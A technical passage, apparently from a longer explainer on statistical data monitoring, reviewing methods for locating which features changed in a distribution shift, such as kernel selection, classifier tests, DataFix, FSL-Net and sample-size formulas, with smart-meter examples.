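In *Variable Selection for Kernel Two-Sample Tests*, Wang, Dey and Xie (2023) replace the penalty on weights with a fixed limit on how many features can have a nonzero weight. Within that limit, they maximise MMD² − λσ², which again favours a large and stable difference. They study three kernels.

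- The **linear kernel** adds up a separate kernel for each feature. The resulting MMD² is a weighted sum of the single-feature values, so it depends only on marginal distributions and is zero for replayed readings.
- The **quadratic kernel** squares that sum, which brings in pairs of features and so changes in how two features depend on each other.
- The **Gaussian kernel** can detect any difference that appears within a group of features no larger than the limit.

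The more general kernels make the search harder. Finding the best subset is NP-hard even with the linear kernel, so no known method is fast on every large problem, but the researchers give approximate algorithms with guarantees for that case. For the other two kernels they use a heuristic, which may return a poor subset. This may explain why the Gaussian kernel, the most flexible of the three, often did worse than the simpler ones in their experiments.

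Wang and colleagues prove that the test can tell the samples apart with enough training rows. The number needed depends mainly on how many features the method selects and only weakly on how many the table has. They do not establish when the method recovers the features that really changed.

In simulations with 100 features, of which 20 had changed, the linear and quadratic kernels made the fewest mistakes in selecting features. All four simulated shifts altered the marginals, so we can't tell from these results how well the linear kernel would handle replays. In hospital records with 39 features, the quadratic kernel distinguished 100 sepsis patients from 100 healthy people with a power of 0.915, compared with 0.835 for the linear kernel and 0.784 for the Gaussian. These figures measure how well the selected features separate the groups. The accuracy of the selection can't be measured because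 nobody knows the correct list of features for these records.

### The most useful features and the changed features

Including a feature that has changed can make a test weaker. Suppose two independent columns each have variance 1, and their means rise by 0.5 and 0.1. With 50 rows in each sample, a test on the first column alone has a power of 71%. A chi-square test on both columns has a power of 62%, because the second column adds more noise than signal. A method that maximises power would drop the second column even though its mean changed.

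Searching for the clearest separation can also select a feature that works correctly. After the heating fault, adding the weather to the heating column doubled the Kullback–Leibler divergence, while adding the bill made no difference. The search may therefore keep the weather, whose thermometer works, and leave out the bill, whose marginal distribution changed. But the discriminating set, which Mitsuzawa and colleagues define as the correct answer, contains the heating, the weather and the bill.

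They prove that the weights that maximise MMD are zero for every feature outside the discriminating set, unless the feature is constant. They do not prove that every feature inside the set receives a positive weight, and they leave the conditions for recovering the full set to future work. More obviously, if the method is limited to selecting 10 features, it cannot return all of the changed features when there are 20. An engineer can start with the selected features, but the others may also have changed.

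### Separate data for selecting and testing

Testing features on the same rows a program used to select them can make unchanged features look significant. Suppose none of the supplier's 200 columns has changed and they are independent. The smallest of the 200 p-values will typically be about 0.0035, so the selected column looks significant only because the program searched all 200. On fresh rows, the same column has a 5% chance of a p-value below 0.05, as it should.

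Wang and colleagues therefore select features on one part of the data and run a permutation test on the other. This controls the rate of false alarms but leaves fewer rows for each step. The validation half in Mitsuzawa and colleagues' first algorithm doesn't provide the same control, because the algorithm already uses the p-values from that half to choose λ. With the default six candidates for λ, the chance that at least one passes the 5% level when there is no shift could be as high as 30%. An engineer who wants a valid final p-value has to set aside a third portion of the data.

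Even then, the test applies to the selected features as a group. If one of five features has changed enough, the group will differ significantly, so a significant result does not show that the other four belong on the list.

Choosing the time of a change from the data creates the same bias. If a program places the boundary between "before" and "after" where the readings differ most, an ordinary test of the two periods will find a difference too often. Ouerfelli, Arlot and colleagues (2026), in *Post Hoc Inference for Component Attribution in Multivariate Change-Point Detection*, address this for features that the user has already divided into two blocks, such as the sensors in the north and south of a water network. They either hold out data for the test or repeat the test over a grid of possible boundaries. If each boundary may be wrong by up to ten rows, trying every combination of the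 start, the change and the end takes up to 21³ = 9,261 tests. Spacing the possible boundaries ten rows apart reduces this to at most 27.

Both procedures control false positives for any kind of distributional change, provided that the rows are independent and the program has found the right number of changes and located them closely enough. But they examine each block separately. If a thief replayed one past day's readings from all the northern sensors, the relations within that block would stay intact and neither block would appear to have changed.

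## Finding changed features with classifiers and pre-trained networks

On large tables, training a classifier is usually much faster than comparing every pair of rows with a kernel, and decision trees also handle categorical columns. The engineer puts the reference and query rows in one table, adds a column that records which sample each row came from, and trains a classifier to predict that column from the features. If the two distributions are the same, no classifier can do better than guessing on rows it has not seen. If the classifier does better, the distributions differ, and the features it relies on may be the ones that changed.

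### Accuracy as a distance

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of two shares: the reference rows that the classifier labels correctly and the query rows that it labels correctly. Suppose it labels a row "query" whenever the row falls in some set A. It is then right about a share q(A) of the query rows and 1 − p(A) of the reference rows, so

2 × (balanced accuracy) − 1 = q(A) − p(A).

The largest possible value of the right-hand side is the *total variation distance* between p and q, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. A classifier reaches this value by labelling a row "query" exactly when it is more probable under q than under p. Any other classifier gives a lower value, so a weak model can miss a real shift.

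In the two-column table of weather and consumption, the best rule labels a row "query" when the weather is cold and consumption low, or the weather mild and consumption high. The rule is right for 50% of the query rows and 80% of the reference rows, so balanced accuracy is 0.65 and the distance is 0.30. With either column alone, the distance is zero. A classifier can therefore detect replayed readings, but only if it can combine columns. A logistic regression with one weight per column would set both weights to zero because neither column's average has changed.

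Hediger, Michel and Näf (2019), in *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing*, test whether two samples differ in distribution by training a random forest to predict which sample each row came from. A *random forest* averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about single columns. The software builds each tree from a random draw of rows and chooses each question from a random selection of columns. About a third of the trees never use a given row, so those trees can predict its origin without a separate test set. The p-value comes from a permutation test, which retrains the forest on shuffled origin labels.

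Their example has five normally distributed features and 300 rows in each sample. The features are independent, except that the last two have a correlation of 0.8 in the query data. The forest detected the shift with a p-value of 0.0099, and only those two features had an importance above the threshold.

Hediger and colleagues nevertheless recommend kernel tests when the change is mostly in how features depend on each other, because forests have less power to detect such changes. This is probably because a tree chooses its splits one at a time. In the weather table, a first split on the weather leaves equal shares of reference and query rows on each side, so it appears useless. Only a second split on consumption separates them. With 200 columns, a tree is unlikely to split on the weather first.

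They also warn about samples of unequal size. With 10,000 reference rows and 500 query rows, a classifier that labels everything "reference" is right 95% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 0.50. A classifier that minimises total errors will label a row "query" only if the row is more than 20 times as probable under q as under p, so it can miss a large shift however much data it gets. The remedy is to lower the cut-off, here by labelling a row "query" whenever the predicted probability of "query" exceeds 4.8%, the share of query rows in the table.

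### Columns that share or hide importance

Software usually measures a feature's importance in one of two ways. *Impurity importance* adds up how much the tree's splits on that feature improve the separation between the two samples. *Permutation importance* is the drop in accuracy when the program shuffles that feature's column. Both can mislead when features are correlated.

Suppose a temperature column rises by one standard deviation. The best classifier has a balanced accuracy of 0.69, and shuffling the column lowers that by 0.19. Suppose the table also contains an exact copy of the column, and the classifier uses the average of the two. Shuffling one copy then lowers balanced accuracy by only 0.06, because the other still shows the shift. In a forest, the two copies also split the impurity importance. With ten copies, each would get about a tenth, and an unrelated column with a smaller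 shift could rank above them all.

In the heating example, the meter fault completely hides the rise in the bill. The best classifier labels a row "query" if the heating reading exceeds the coldness by more than half a unit, and it ignores the bill. The bill becomes useful only after the heating column is removed. The table shows what happens if an engineer with unlimited data repeatedly removes the column with the highest permutation importance.

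| Round | Columns | Balanced accuracy | Distance | Accuracy lost by shuffling | Column removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cold, heating, bill | 0.69 | 0.38 | Heating 0.19, cold 0.08, bill 0 | Heating |
| 2 | Cold, bill | 0.64 | 0.28 | Bill 0.14, cold 0.04 | Bill |
| 3 | Cold | 0.50 | 0 | – | None |

Reading the importances once would have given heating and cold, as the score test does. Repeating the procedure gives heating and the bill, the smallest removable set. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013) recommend similar repetition in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, after a theoretical study of how correlation affects permutation importance. But they discard the least important features in each round, because they want to keep the useful ones.

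A real forest would give the bill some importance even in the first round, because the bill is a good substitute whenever the random selection of features for a question leaves out heating. Consistent with this, *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, by Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues, reports simulations in which forests gave correlated predictors a higher share of the importance. The work was prompted by apparently contradictory conclusions in earlier studies. Correlation can raise a feature's importance when the feature substitutes for one that was left out, but it can also lower it when another available feature carries the same information.

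*Handling Correlations in Random Forests* proposes grouping correlated features and replacing each group with one synthetic variable. This makes the ranking more reliable, but the engineer then has to inspect a group of columns instead of one. The synthetic variable can also hide a change within the group, as a principal component can.

### Removing columns in rounds

In 2023, Barrabés and colleagues introduced DataFix, which works by repeatedly removing features. Its DF-Locate component finds the changed features, and its DF-Correct component replaces their values.

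1. Train a random forest on 80% of the rows and estimate the total variation distance on the other 20%. Do this five times, so that every row serves once as test data, and average the results.
2. Calculate the impurity importance of each column and rescale the values so that they add up to 1.
3. Go down the list from the most important column until the running total reaches τ times the distance, where τ is a fixed setting. From the columns passed, select those with an importance above 1/d, the average for d columns.
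4. Remove the selected columns and return to step 1. Stop when the distance is no more than 0.02, half the columns are gone, or step 3 selects nothing.
5. Plot the distance against the number of columns removed, smooth the curve and find its *knee*, the point where it flattens. Flag only the columns removed up to that point.

Suppose τ is 0.1 and the distance for the supplier's 200 columns is 0.6. The running total must then reach 0.06. If the top three importances are 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02, the program removes two columns. Later, when the distance has fallen to 0.1, the total need only reach 0.01, and the program often removes only one column. A larger τ means fewer rounds but removes more healthy columns. The researchers tuned τ on 15 simulated tables, each with 1,000 features, of which 200 had changed.

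The last step is useful because the loop can run too long. Once the changed columns are gone, the forest may still separate the samples slightly by chance, and the program then removes unchanged columns. The stopping threshold, like the usual PSI cut-offs, does not depend on sample size. When there is no shift, the estimated distance will exceed 0.02 roughly 19% of the time with 1,000 rows in each sample, but less than 1% of the time with 10,000.

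The threshold also rules out detecting changes that affect very few rows. Springer and Laio (2026), in *Unsupervised Domain Shift Detection with Interpretable Subspace Attribution*, simulated two samples of 50,000 rows with 20 features and added to one a small group of rows that were unusual in five features. If the group has 300 rows, the total variation distance is at most 0.006, so DF-Locate would normally stop in its first round.

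Springer and Laio found that a neural classifier did poorly on the same data. Few of the added rows were among the 400 it rated most typical of the enlarged sample. Their own method looks for rows whose nearest neighbours come unusually often from the same sample, then searches for the feature weights that make this clustering strongest. With about 250 added rows or more, it selected mostly the correct five features. The test covers only one simulated group, but it shows that a classifier trained on the whole table can overlook a small cluster that a local search finds.

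### Training a network on simulated faults

DF-Locate has to train new forests for every table and every round. The Feature Shift Localization Network (FSL-Net), which Barrabés and colleagues presented in 2025, needs no training on the user's data. The researchers trained it once on many tables in which they had corrupted some columns themselves, so they had the correct label for every column. For a new pair of samples, FSL-Net estimates each column's probability of corruption in one pass.

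It first calculates numbers, called *descriptors*, for each column of each sample. Some are statistics of the column's marginal distribution, such as the mean, median, standard deviation and a 100-bin histogram. These statistics cannot reveal a replay, so two small neural networks add descriptors that depend on several columns.

The simpler of the two slides a window of 75 neighbouring columns across each row. At each position, it calculates weighted sums of the values in the window, sets negative sums to zero and averages the results over all rows. Such an average can change with the correlation between columns. For example, if two meters have standard normal readings x₁ and x₂ with a correlation of 0.6, the average of max(0, x₁ − x₂) is 0.36. If a thief replays one meter's readings and the correlation falls to zero, the average rises to 0.56, although neither meter's marginal distribution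 has changed.

FSL-Net then compares the two samples by squaring the difference in each descriptor and dividing by the size of the reference descriptors. Another neural network, the *prediction network*, turns these differences into the probabilities, and the software flags every column with a probability above 0.5.

The window makes the result depend on the order of the columns. Two related columns that are 100 places apart never appear in the same window, so a change in their relation may go unnoticed. Barrabés and colleagues shuffled the columns during training to make the order matter less, but they describe the result as only approximately independent of column order. The network may suit images and DNA sequences, where neighbouring columns tend to be related, better than a business table with columns in arbitrary order.

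The researchers collected 1,032 tables from OpenML, a public repository, and simulated another 368. They trained the network on 1,350 of these 1,400 tables and used the other 50 for validation. In each training step, they took up to 10,000 rows and 256 columns from a table, split the rows into two halves and corrupted up to 25% of the columns in one half. They used eight kinds of corruption and more often chose the ones that the network handled badly. They trained the final version for seven days.

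### Results on the shared benchmark

Both systems face the same benchmark, which Barrabés and colleagues created for DataFix. It has 12 datasets with between 8 and 198,473 features and between 1,444 and 70,000 rows, including gas-sensor readings, images, health records and dog DNA. For each one, the researchers split the rows at random into a reference half and a query half. They then corrupted 5%, 10% or 25% of the query columns in one of ten ways:

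- replacing the values with random numbers
- reversing the scale, so that x becomes 1 − x
- shuffling each column separately
- adding or subtracting a small constant at random
- rounding every value to 0 or 1
- reversing a share of the values
- passing the values through a neural network
- shuffling all the chosen columns together, so that they still match each other
- replacing numbers with predictions from similar rows
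- replacing categories with predictions from similar rows

Not every corruption suits every kind of column, and some come in three strengths. Altogether there are 342 tests. FSL-Net's average F1 score over them is 0.894. Versions with parts missing scored lower:

| Version of FSL-Net | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Marginal statistics with the best fixed threshold | 0.307 |
| Marginal statistics and prediction network | 0.710 |
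| The same with the 75-column window | 0.855 |
| The same with the deeper network instead of the window | 0.878 |
| Complete, three days of training | 0.889 |
| Complete, seven days of training | 0.894 |

This version averages 0.710, but it uses only marginal distributions, so it cannot recognise shuffled columns. Shuffling accounts for only 72 of the 342 tests, so a method that failed all of those and was perfect on the rest would still average 0.79. An engineer worried about replay attacks should therefore look at the results for shuffled columns separately.

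The researchers compared their systems with general *feature selection* methods, which look for the columns most useful for predicting a label, here the origin of the row. Two of these, mutual information and SelectKBest, score each column separately and fail completely when the columns are shuffled. MRMR and Fast-CMIM also fail, even though they consider how columns overlap. DataFix, FSL-Net and the conditional tests by Kulinski and colleagues do find shuffled columns.

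| Method | Told how many columns changed? | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, SelectKBest | No | Shuffled columns |
| MRMR, Fast-CMIM | No | Shuffled columns; too slow for the two DNA tables |
| Conditional tests | Yes | Poor results without this number; two of the four variants too slow for the larger tables |
| DataFix | No | Predicted categories; tables with many columns |
| FSL-Net | No | Small added constants; predicted numbers |

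DataFix did better than the conditional tests overall, but the Gaussian score test and the flow beat it on two of the 15 simulated tables when those two methods had the true number of corrupt columns. Both tables had changes in dependence alone.

Barrabés and colleagues describe FSL-Net and DataFix as comparably accurate on the benchmark. They also tested both on two more image collections. On CIFAR-10, FSL-Net had an F1 score of 0.957 and DataFix 0.891. On COIL-100, a set of object photographs, DataFix was slightly ahead, with 0.981 against 0.972.

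The methods differ more clearly in speed. FSL-Net was on average 35.8 times as fast as DataFix. It was 136 times as fast on a table of 1,227 health traits, where DataFix took up to 13 hours and FSL-Net took two minutes, but only about nine times as fast on CIFAR-10 and about six times as fast on COIL-100. These times exclude the seven days spent training FSL-Net, which users of the published model do not have to repeat.

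Slower methods often hit the 30-hour limit per test. In the FSL-Net comparison, a method that did not finish a test received the lowest F1 score that any competing method had reached on it, so the averages for slow methods partly reflect other methods' scores. FSL-Net also outperformed the conditional tests in a second comparison, which used medians and needed no substitute scores.

### What a random split leaves out

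The team that built both systems also built the benchmark and produced the scores. Some of the corruptions used to test FSL-Net closely resemble those it was trained on, although the two sets are nominally different. In training, for example, the researchers replaced a column with random draws from its reference distribution, which has nearly the same effect as the shuffling used in the test. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that the network works on new tables than that it detects new kinds of corruption.

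The random split is a more serious limitation. Both halves come from the same dataset, so every column the researchers did not alter has the same distribution in both, apart from chance. In the supplier's data, other columns may also have shifted. Last week may have been colder than the average week in the training data, and the new customers in small flats use less electricity.

A classifier can combine small changes like these across columns. Suppose the 200 columns are independent and the mean of each has shifted by a tenth of a standard deviation. With 1,000 rows in each sample, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on a single column would usually miss the shift. But the best classifier for the whole table has a balanced accuracy of 0.76, which corresponds to a total variation distance of 0.52.

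Now suppose one of the columns has a fault that moves it by a full standard deviation instead. The distance is 0.61. Removing the faulty column lowers it to 0.52, still far above DF-Locate's threshold, so the program would go on removing healthy columns. With half the columns removed, the distance is still 0.38. The knee might still come right after the faulty column, where the curve becomes less steep, but the benchmark contains no such case. It also contains no uncorrupted query sample, so it gives no false-alarm rate.

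Real shifts can also involve many features. Springer and Laio compared groups of healthy people, matched for age and sex, whose electrocardiograms came from different mixes of recording devices. Their method selected between 120 and 140 of the 782 features. Nobody knows the correct list, or whether the remaining features have the same distribution in both groups. Springer and Laio also caution that something other than the devices may have caused part of the difference.

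Pre-trained models have become more general. *TabMF* (2026) turns networks trained to make predictions from tables into encoders that summarise a whole dataset, including its labels, in one vector. It did particularly well at assessing distribution shift. But comparing two such vectors gives an overall difference between datasets, which can detect a shift without showing which features changed. FSL-Net can localise the shift because it keeps a separate set of descriptors for each column.

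An engineer can test DataFix or FSL-Net under more realistic conditions by replacing the random split with two past periods in which all the instruments worked. She first runs the method on the unaltered data to see how many columns it flags when there is no fault. Then she corrupts a few columns in the later period and checks whether the method flags them too. Natural change between the periods can greatly affect the results, as Kulinski and colleagues found when they kept their rows in time order.

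## Planning how much data is needed

Before running any of these methods, the engineer must decide how many recent rows to compare with the reference data. She will miss faults if she uses too few, but waiting for too many may mean days of bad forecasts. To calculate the number, she has to specify the smallest change worth finding, the false-alarm rate she will accept and the statistical power she wants.

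### A change in one feature

Suppose a column has variance 1 and its mean moves by δ standard deviations. With n rows in each sample, the difference between the two sample means has a standard error of √(2/n). A two-sided test at level α raises an alarm when this difference exceeds z₁₋α/₂ standard errors, where z_u is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability u. After the shift, the difference averages δ/√(2/n) standard errors and still varies by about one. The test therefore has power β when δ/√(2/n) = z₁₋α/₂ + z_β, which gives

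n = 2(z₁₋α/₂ + z_β)² / δ².

At the 5% level with 90% power, the sum in brackets is 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24. Finding a shift of 0.2 standard deviations then takes about 525 rows per sample, and a shift half as large takes four times as many. The number of features matters much less, even with the Bonferroni correction:

| Features tested | Level for each feature | Rows per sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 525 |
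| 25 | 0.002 | 960 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 1,130 |
| 200 | 0.00025 | 1,220 |
| 10,000 | 0.000005 | 1,710 |

For a share p, the variance is p(1 − p) instead of 1. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in the share of rows with high consumption takes about 2,090 rows per sample at the 5% level. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs more rows than the formula gives for a mean shift, because it also responds to changes in shape.

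The engineer usually has more reference rows than query rows. With n reference rows and c = z₁₋α/₂ + z_β, the number of query rows she needs is

m = c²n / (nδ² − c²).

For 200 columns and a shift of 0.2, about 650 query rows are needed with 10,000 reference rows, and 1,570 with 1,000. With 611 or fewer reference rows, the denominator is zero or negative, and no query sample is large enough. Ba derives a formula of the same form for divergences between categorical distributions and concludes that a monitoring program with too few reference rows must first collect more. He also advises against drawing conclusions from the absence of an alarm if the power to detect the smallest relevant change is below 80%.

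The formula also shows why finding every shifted column takes more data than finding at least one. Suppose 4 of 200 independent columns have each shifted by 0.2 standard deviations. With 610 rows per sample, the test has a 90% chance of flagging at least one of the four. Flagging all four with the same probability takes about 1,570 rows per sample.

### Fitting a Gaussian to many features

Conditional tests also require estimating how the features depend on each other. A Gaussian model of 200 features has 20,100 variances and covariances, and the score method needs the inverse of the whole covariance matrix. With 200 rows or fewer, the sample covariance matrix has no inverse. With more rows, the inverse exists, but for normal data its entries are too large on average by a factor of (n − 1)/(n − d − 2), where n is the number of rows and d is the number of features. For 200 features, the factor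 is 12 with 220 rows, 2.0 with 400 and 1.25 with 1,000.

Errors in individual matrix entries also add up. If the d columns are independent and each has variance 1, sampling noise in the two inverse matrices adds roughly 2(d + 1)/n to each column's expected squared score difference, where n is the number of rows. For 200 columns and 1,000 rows, that is 0.40, ten times the 0.04 that a shift of 0.2 standard deviations adds. The two are about equal at 10,000 rows. The bootstrap threshold accounts for the average noise, but a real change still has to stand out from the noise's random variation around that average.

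A simpler conditional test can need fewer rows than a marginal one. If the other columns explain 75% of a column's variance, an offset of 0.2 standard deviations equals 0.4 conditional standard deviations, and the test would need about 305 rows instead of 1,220. Estimating one regression from both samples adds about half a row for each of the other columns, which brings the total to roughly 410. But this test assumes that the relations between columns have not changed, so it is unsuitable for replayed readings.

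To detect a changed relation, the engineer can compare *partial correlations*, the correlations that remain between two columns after removing what the others explain. By Fisher's standard approximation, detecting a fall from 0.2 to zero takes

n = 2c² / (artanh 0.2)² + k + 3

rows per sample, where k is the number of other columns. This is about 510 rows for a table with only two columns and 710 when there are 198 others. Testing all 19,900 pairs with a Bonferroni correction raises it to 1,950.

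### Recovering a sparse difference

In a Gaussian model, a zero in the inverse covariance matrix means that two columns are independent given all the others. If most entries are zero, the matrix is *sparse*, and software can estimate it from far fewer rows. *A Constrained L1 Minimization Approach to Sparse Precision Matrix Estimation* (2011) compares two estimation methods for n rows and d columns. The established method, a penalised likelihood, has a guarantee when n exceeds a constant times r² log d, where r is the largest number of nonzero entries in any row of the matrix. The paper's own method requires only that log d be small compared with n. Log d grows slowly, from 5.3 at 200 columns to 9.9 at 20,000.

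The supplier's matrix may not be sparse, but most relations between columns stay the same from month to month, so the difference between the reference and query matrices may be. In 2014, Zhao, Cai and Li published a way to estimate this difference, Δ = Q − P, without estimating either inverse matrix. It relies on the identity

Σ_p Δ Σ_q = Σ_p − Σ_q.

The method picks the matrix Δ with the smallest sum of absolute entries among all those that satisfy this to within a small tolerance for the sample covariances. It then sets the smallest entries to zero.

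Yuan, Xi and colleagues (2015), in *Differential Network Analysis via Lasso Penalized D-Trace Loss*, discuss the two conditions behind the 2014 guarantee:

- Δ has few nonzero entries, and the sum of their absolute values stays below a fixed bound however many features there are.
- Covariances between different features are small. If Δ has s nonzero entries and every feature has variance 1, this condition implies that no correlation in either sample exceeds 1/(2s).

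These are strong conditions. If somebody replays a sensor that depends directly on four others, all 25 entries among those five sensors generally change, so s = 25 and no correlation may exceed 0.02. The four neighbours would then explain only about 0.2% of the sensor's variance. The proof therefore doesn't cover the sensor networks where a replay is easiest to detect, though the method may still work when the conditions don't hold.

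Yuan and colleagues replace the limit on correlations with a weaker condition. Let S be the set of changed entries and Γ = (Σ_p ⊗ Σ_q + Σ_q ⊗ Σ_p)/2, where ⊗ multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. They require

‖Γ_eS Γ_SS⁻¹‖₁ < 1

for every unchanged entry e. Roughly, products of features from unchanged pairs must not correlate strongly with products from changed pairs. Their own estimator then recovers the changed entries and their signs with high probability, provided that the smaller sample exceeds a constant times log d and every changed entry exceeds a constant times √(log d / min(n, m)). The constants depend on s, so the slow growth with log d applies only while the number of changes stays fixed.

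Liu, Suzuki and colleagues (2014), in *Support Consistency of Direct Sparse-Change Learning in Markov Networks*, drop the Gaussian assumption. They model the ratio of the two densities, r(x; θ) = q(x)/p(x), as the exponential of a sum of terms that each involve at most two features, divided by a constant that makes the ratio average 1 over the reference distribution. An unchanged pair has a coefficient of zero, and a penalty with weight λ pushes small coefficients to zero. With s now counting changed pairs, including a feature paired with itself, their theorem assumes the following:

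- The model is correct for some true parameter θ*.
- Let I be the matrix of second derivatives of the fitting objective at θ*. Its block for the changed pairs, I_SS, has all eigenvalues above some λ_min > 0, so the data can distinguish the effects of those pairs.
- Every unchanged pair t satisfies ‖I_tS I_SS⁻¹‖₁ ≤ 1 − a for some a between 0 and 1.
- The second and third derivatives of the objective stay bounded for all parameters within a distance ‖θ*‖ of θ*.
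- For the same parameters and every real number u, E_p[exp(u(r − 1))] ≤ exp(10u²). The ratio therefore rarely strays far from 1, and its variance is at most 20.
- Every changed pair has a coefficient of size at least (10/λ_min)√s λ.
- The penalty weight λ is at least a constant times √(log((d² + d)/2)/m) and below a fixed upper limit.

Under these assumptions, the method finds exactly the changed pairs with high probability if

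m ≥ L s² log((d² + d)/2) and n ≥ M m² g(d),

where L and M are constants and g(d) = log(d² + d)/[log((d² + d)/2)]², which is about 0.11 for 200 features. The reference sample must grow with the square of the query sample because the method uses it to estimate the constant in the ratio. If the ratio has fixed positive lower and upper bounds, and the reference data meet some further conditions, the smaller sample only has to exceed a constant times s² log((d² + d)/2). Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this version excludes ordinary Gaussian distributions, although it allows truncated ones.

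Their simulations support the slow growth with the number of features but not the s² term, which they call overly conservative. The number of query rows needed for exact recovery depended only mildly on the number of changed pairs. The size of the reference sample did matter. With 500 reference rows, the success rate never reached 100% and eventually fell as the query sample grew. Using n = 0.01m² reference rows for m query rows worked, which means 10,000 reference rows for 1,000 query rows.

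An engineer can't use any of these results to choose a sample size, because the constants are unknown or very large. *Learning High-Dimensional Differential Graphs From Multi-Attribute Data* (2023) bounds the estimation error when the smaller sample exceeds an explicit limit that includes the factor (96s)² log d. For d = 200 features and s = 25 changed entries, that factor alone is about 30 million.

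Sparse estimation can also remove real changes. *Benchmarking precision matrix estimation methods for differential co-expression network analysis* finds that the choice of estimator strongly influences the resulting gene networks, and warns that very sparse estimators may delete too many true links. When the query sample is small, another option is to use the reference data as well. In *Trans-Glasso*, Zhao, Ma and Kolar (2024) pool related datasets to estimate the precision-matrix entries they share, then correct for the differences. In their simulations, this helps mainly when the sample of interest is small.

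Even a perfect list of changed pairs may not identify the faulty feature. In the earlier example of three correlated meters, replaying one changes every entry of the inverse covariance matrix, so the engineer would still have to compare the sizes of the changes.

### Nearest neighbours in many dimensions

Nearest-neighbour methods don't need sparsity, but the amount of data they require grows much faster with the number of features. Suppose a program estimates a smooth conditional mean given D other features by averaging the k nearest of n rows. The average has a random error of about 1/√k. The neighbours lie at a distance of about (k/n)^(1/D), which adds a second error of that order. When k is chosen to balance the two errors, the total error shrinks like n^(−1/(D + 2)).

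Halving the error therefore takes 2^(D + 2) times as many rows, where D is the number of other features. The multiple is 8 for one other feature, 4,096 for ten and 67 million for the 24 other sensors in a network of 25. It is smaller for the neighbour method if the data vary in only a few directions. With a correctly specified Gaussian model, halving the error takes only four times as many rows, once there are many more rows than features.

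### Evidence from simulations

Ba simulates a variable with five categories and changes the shares of two of them. He flags any category that contributes more than 40% of the G-test statistic. This rule flagged exactly the two changed categories in 61% of runs with 500 rows per sample, 83% with 1,000 and 98% with 5,000. In a separate simulation with 1,000 rows, the G-test detected a shift of the same overall size in 99.9% of runs.

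These results concern categories within one feature, so they don't measure how many rows it takes to find a changed feature. The figures are also inconsistent, because at most two categories can each contribute more than 40%, yet Ba reports an average of 2.4 flagged categories at 500 rows. The pattern agrees with the calculation for the four shifted columns, but the exact percentages are doubtful.

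The sliding-window simulation by Kulinski and colleagues concerns features. The table shows how its results for three attacked sensors on the complete graph changed with window size. The program checked the window after every 50 new rows.

| Rows in window | Detection precision / recall | Localisation precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.87 / 0.63 | 0.29 / 0.21 |
| 400 | 0.80 / 1.00 | 0.41 / 0.52 |
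| 600 | 0.69 / 1.00 | 0.49 / 0.70 |
| 800 | 0.66 / 1.00 | 0.48 / 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.60 / 1.00 | 0.46 / 0.76 |

Localisation recall at 200 rows is low partly because the program missed 37% of the attacks. Dividing by detection recall removes this effect. When it detected an attack, the program found about 33% of the attacked sensors with 200 rows and 76% with 1,000. Localisation precision improved less because sensors flagged after false alarms also count against it.

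Kulinski and colleagues present the fall in detection precision as a trade-off between detection and localisation, but they don't explain it. A correctly calibrated test has the same false-alarm rate at any window size, so the fall may come from their set-up. The reported detection delays are all multiples of a third, which suggests they ran each setting only three times.

The benefit of a larger window also depends on the network. When the window grew from 200 to 1,000 rows, localisation recall rose from 0.53 to 0.81 on the grid and from 0.81 to 0.90 on the cycle, but fell from 0.48 to 0.46 on the random graph. Some sensors in the random graph have only one neighbour or none, and more rows can't help with those.

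A larger window also takes longer to fill with faulty rows. If a meter gains an offset of 0.2 standard deviations and a tenth of the rows in the window come from after the fault, the window's mean has moved by 0.02 standard deviations. The engineer can use a short window to raise the alarm and a longer one to decide which device to inspect.

### Testing the plan on altered data

The formulas give a starting point, but real columns are rarely normally distributed and depend on each other in unknown ways. The engineer can measure how well a given window size works by adding known faults to clean data.

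1. Take reference rows from one fault-free period and a query window of the planned size from a later one. Use consecutive rows, because readings close together in time are often related.
2. Choose a fault and the smallest size worth finding, such as an offset of 0.2 standard deviations in one column. To simulate a replay, shuffle the column's query values, or shuffle several columns together if one attacker controls them all.
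3. Recalculate any columns that depend on the altered one. A fault in the heating readings, for example, must also reach the bill.
4. Run the whole procedure, including model fitting, thresholds and corrections for multiple tests. Record whether it raises an alarm and which columns it flags.
5. Repeat this with different rows and altered columns, and do the same number of runs without a fault. Calculate the false-alarm rate, the detection rate, and the precision and recall of the flagged columns.
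6. Increase the window until recall reaches the target, while checking that the false-alarm rate stays acceptable.

With 400 independent runs, a measured recall of 90% has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Windows drawn from the same few weeks overlap, so the true uncertainty is larger.

She can first check her program on 200 independent normal columns, with one of them shifted by 0.2 standard deviations. For a test of means with the Bonferroni correction, the formula gives a recall of about 31% with 500 rows per sample, 79% with 1,000 and 97% with 1,500. If the program's recall is much lower, it probably contains an error.

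On the real table, she should calculate recall separately for each altered column, because an average can hide columns that the method never finds. If recall for a replayed column stays low as the window grows, the table may contain too little information about that column. Adding a second sensor that measures a related quantity would then help more than waiting for more rows.

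## Recognising a change in the mix of subpopulations

More rows will not help the engineer find the faulty column if no column is faulty. When the supplier acquires 30,000 customers in small flats, every device still works, and a flat's readings look just like those from flats in the training data. Only the share of flats has changed. In a *mixture-rate change* like this one, each subpopulation, or group, keeps its own distribution while its share of the data changes. If group k has the distribution fₖ, a share πₖ of the reference data and a share π′ₖ of the query data, then

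p(x) = Σₖ πₖ fₖ(x) and q(x) = Σₖ π′ₖ fₖ(x).

A change in the mix of subpopulations is a shift in the distribution of group membership. If the table has a column that records the group, such as type of dwelling, that column is the source, and the shift is a simple case of the sparse joint shift that Chen, Zaharia and Zou study. Without such a column, no feature in the table is the source.

The engineer should still be told about the change. *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (2023) treats a change in the patient population as a sign that a medical device may be operating outside its intended use. But the engineer should respond by checking or retraining the model rather than looking for a broken sensor.

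### Ten features and two groups

Suppose a table has ten features and two groups, A and B. Within each group, the features are independent and have variance 1. Every feature has mean 0 in group A and mean 3 in group B. Group B's share rises from 30% to 70%.

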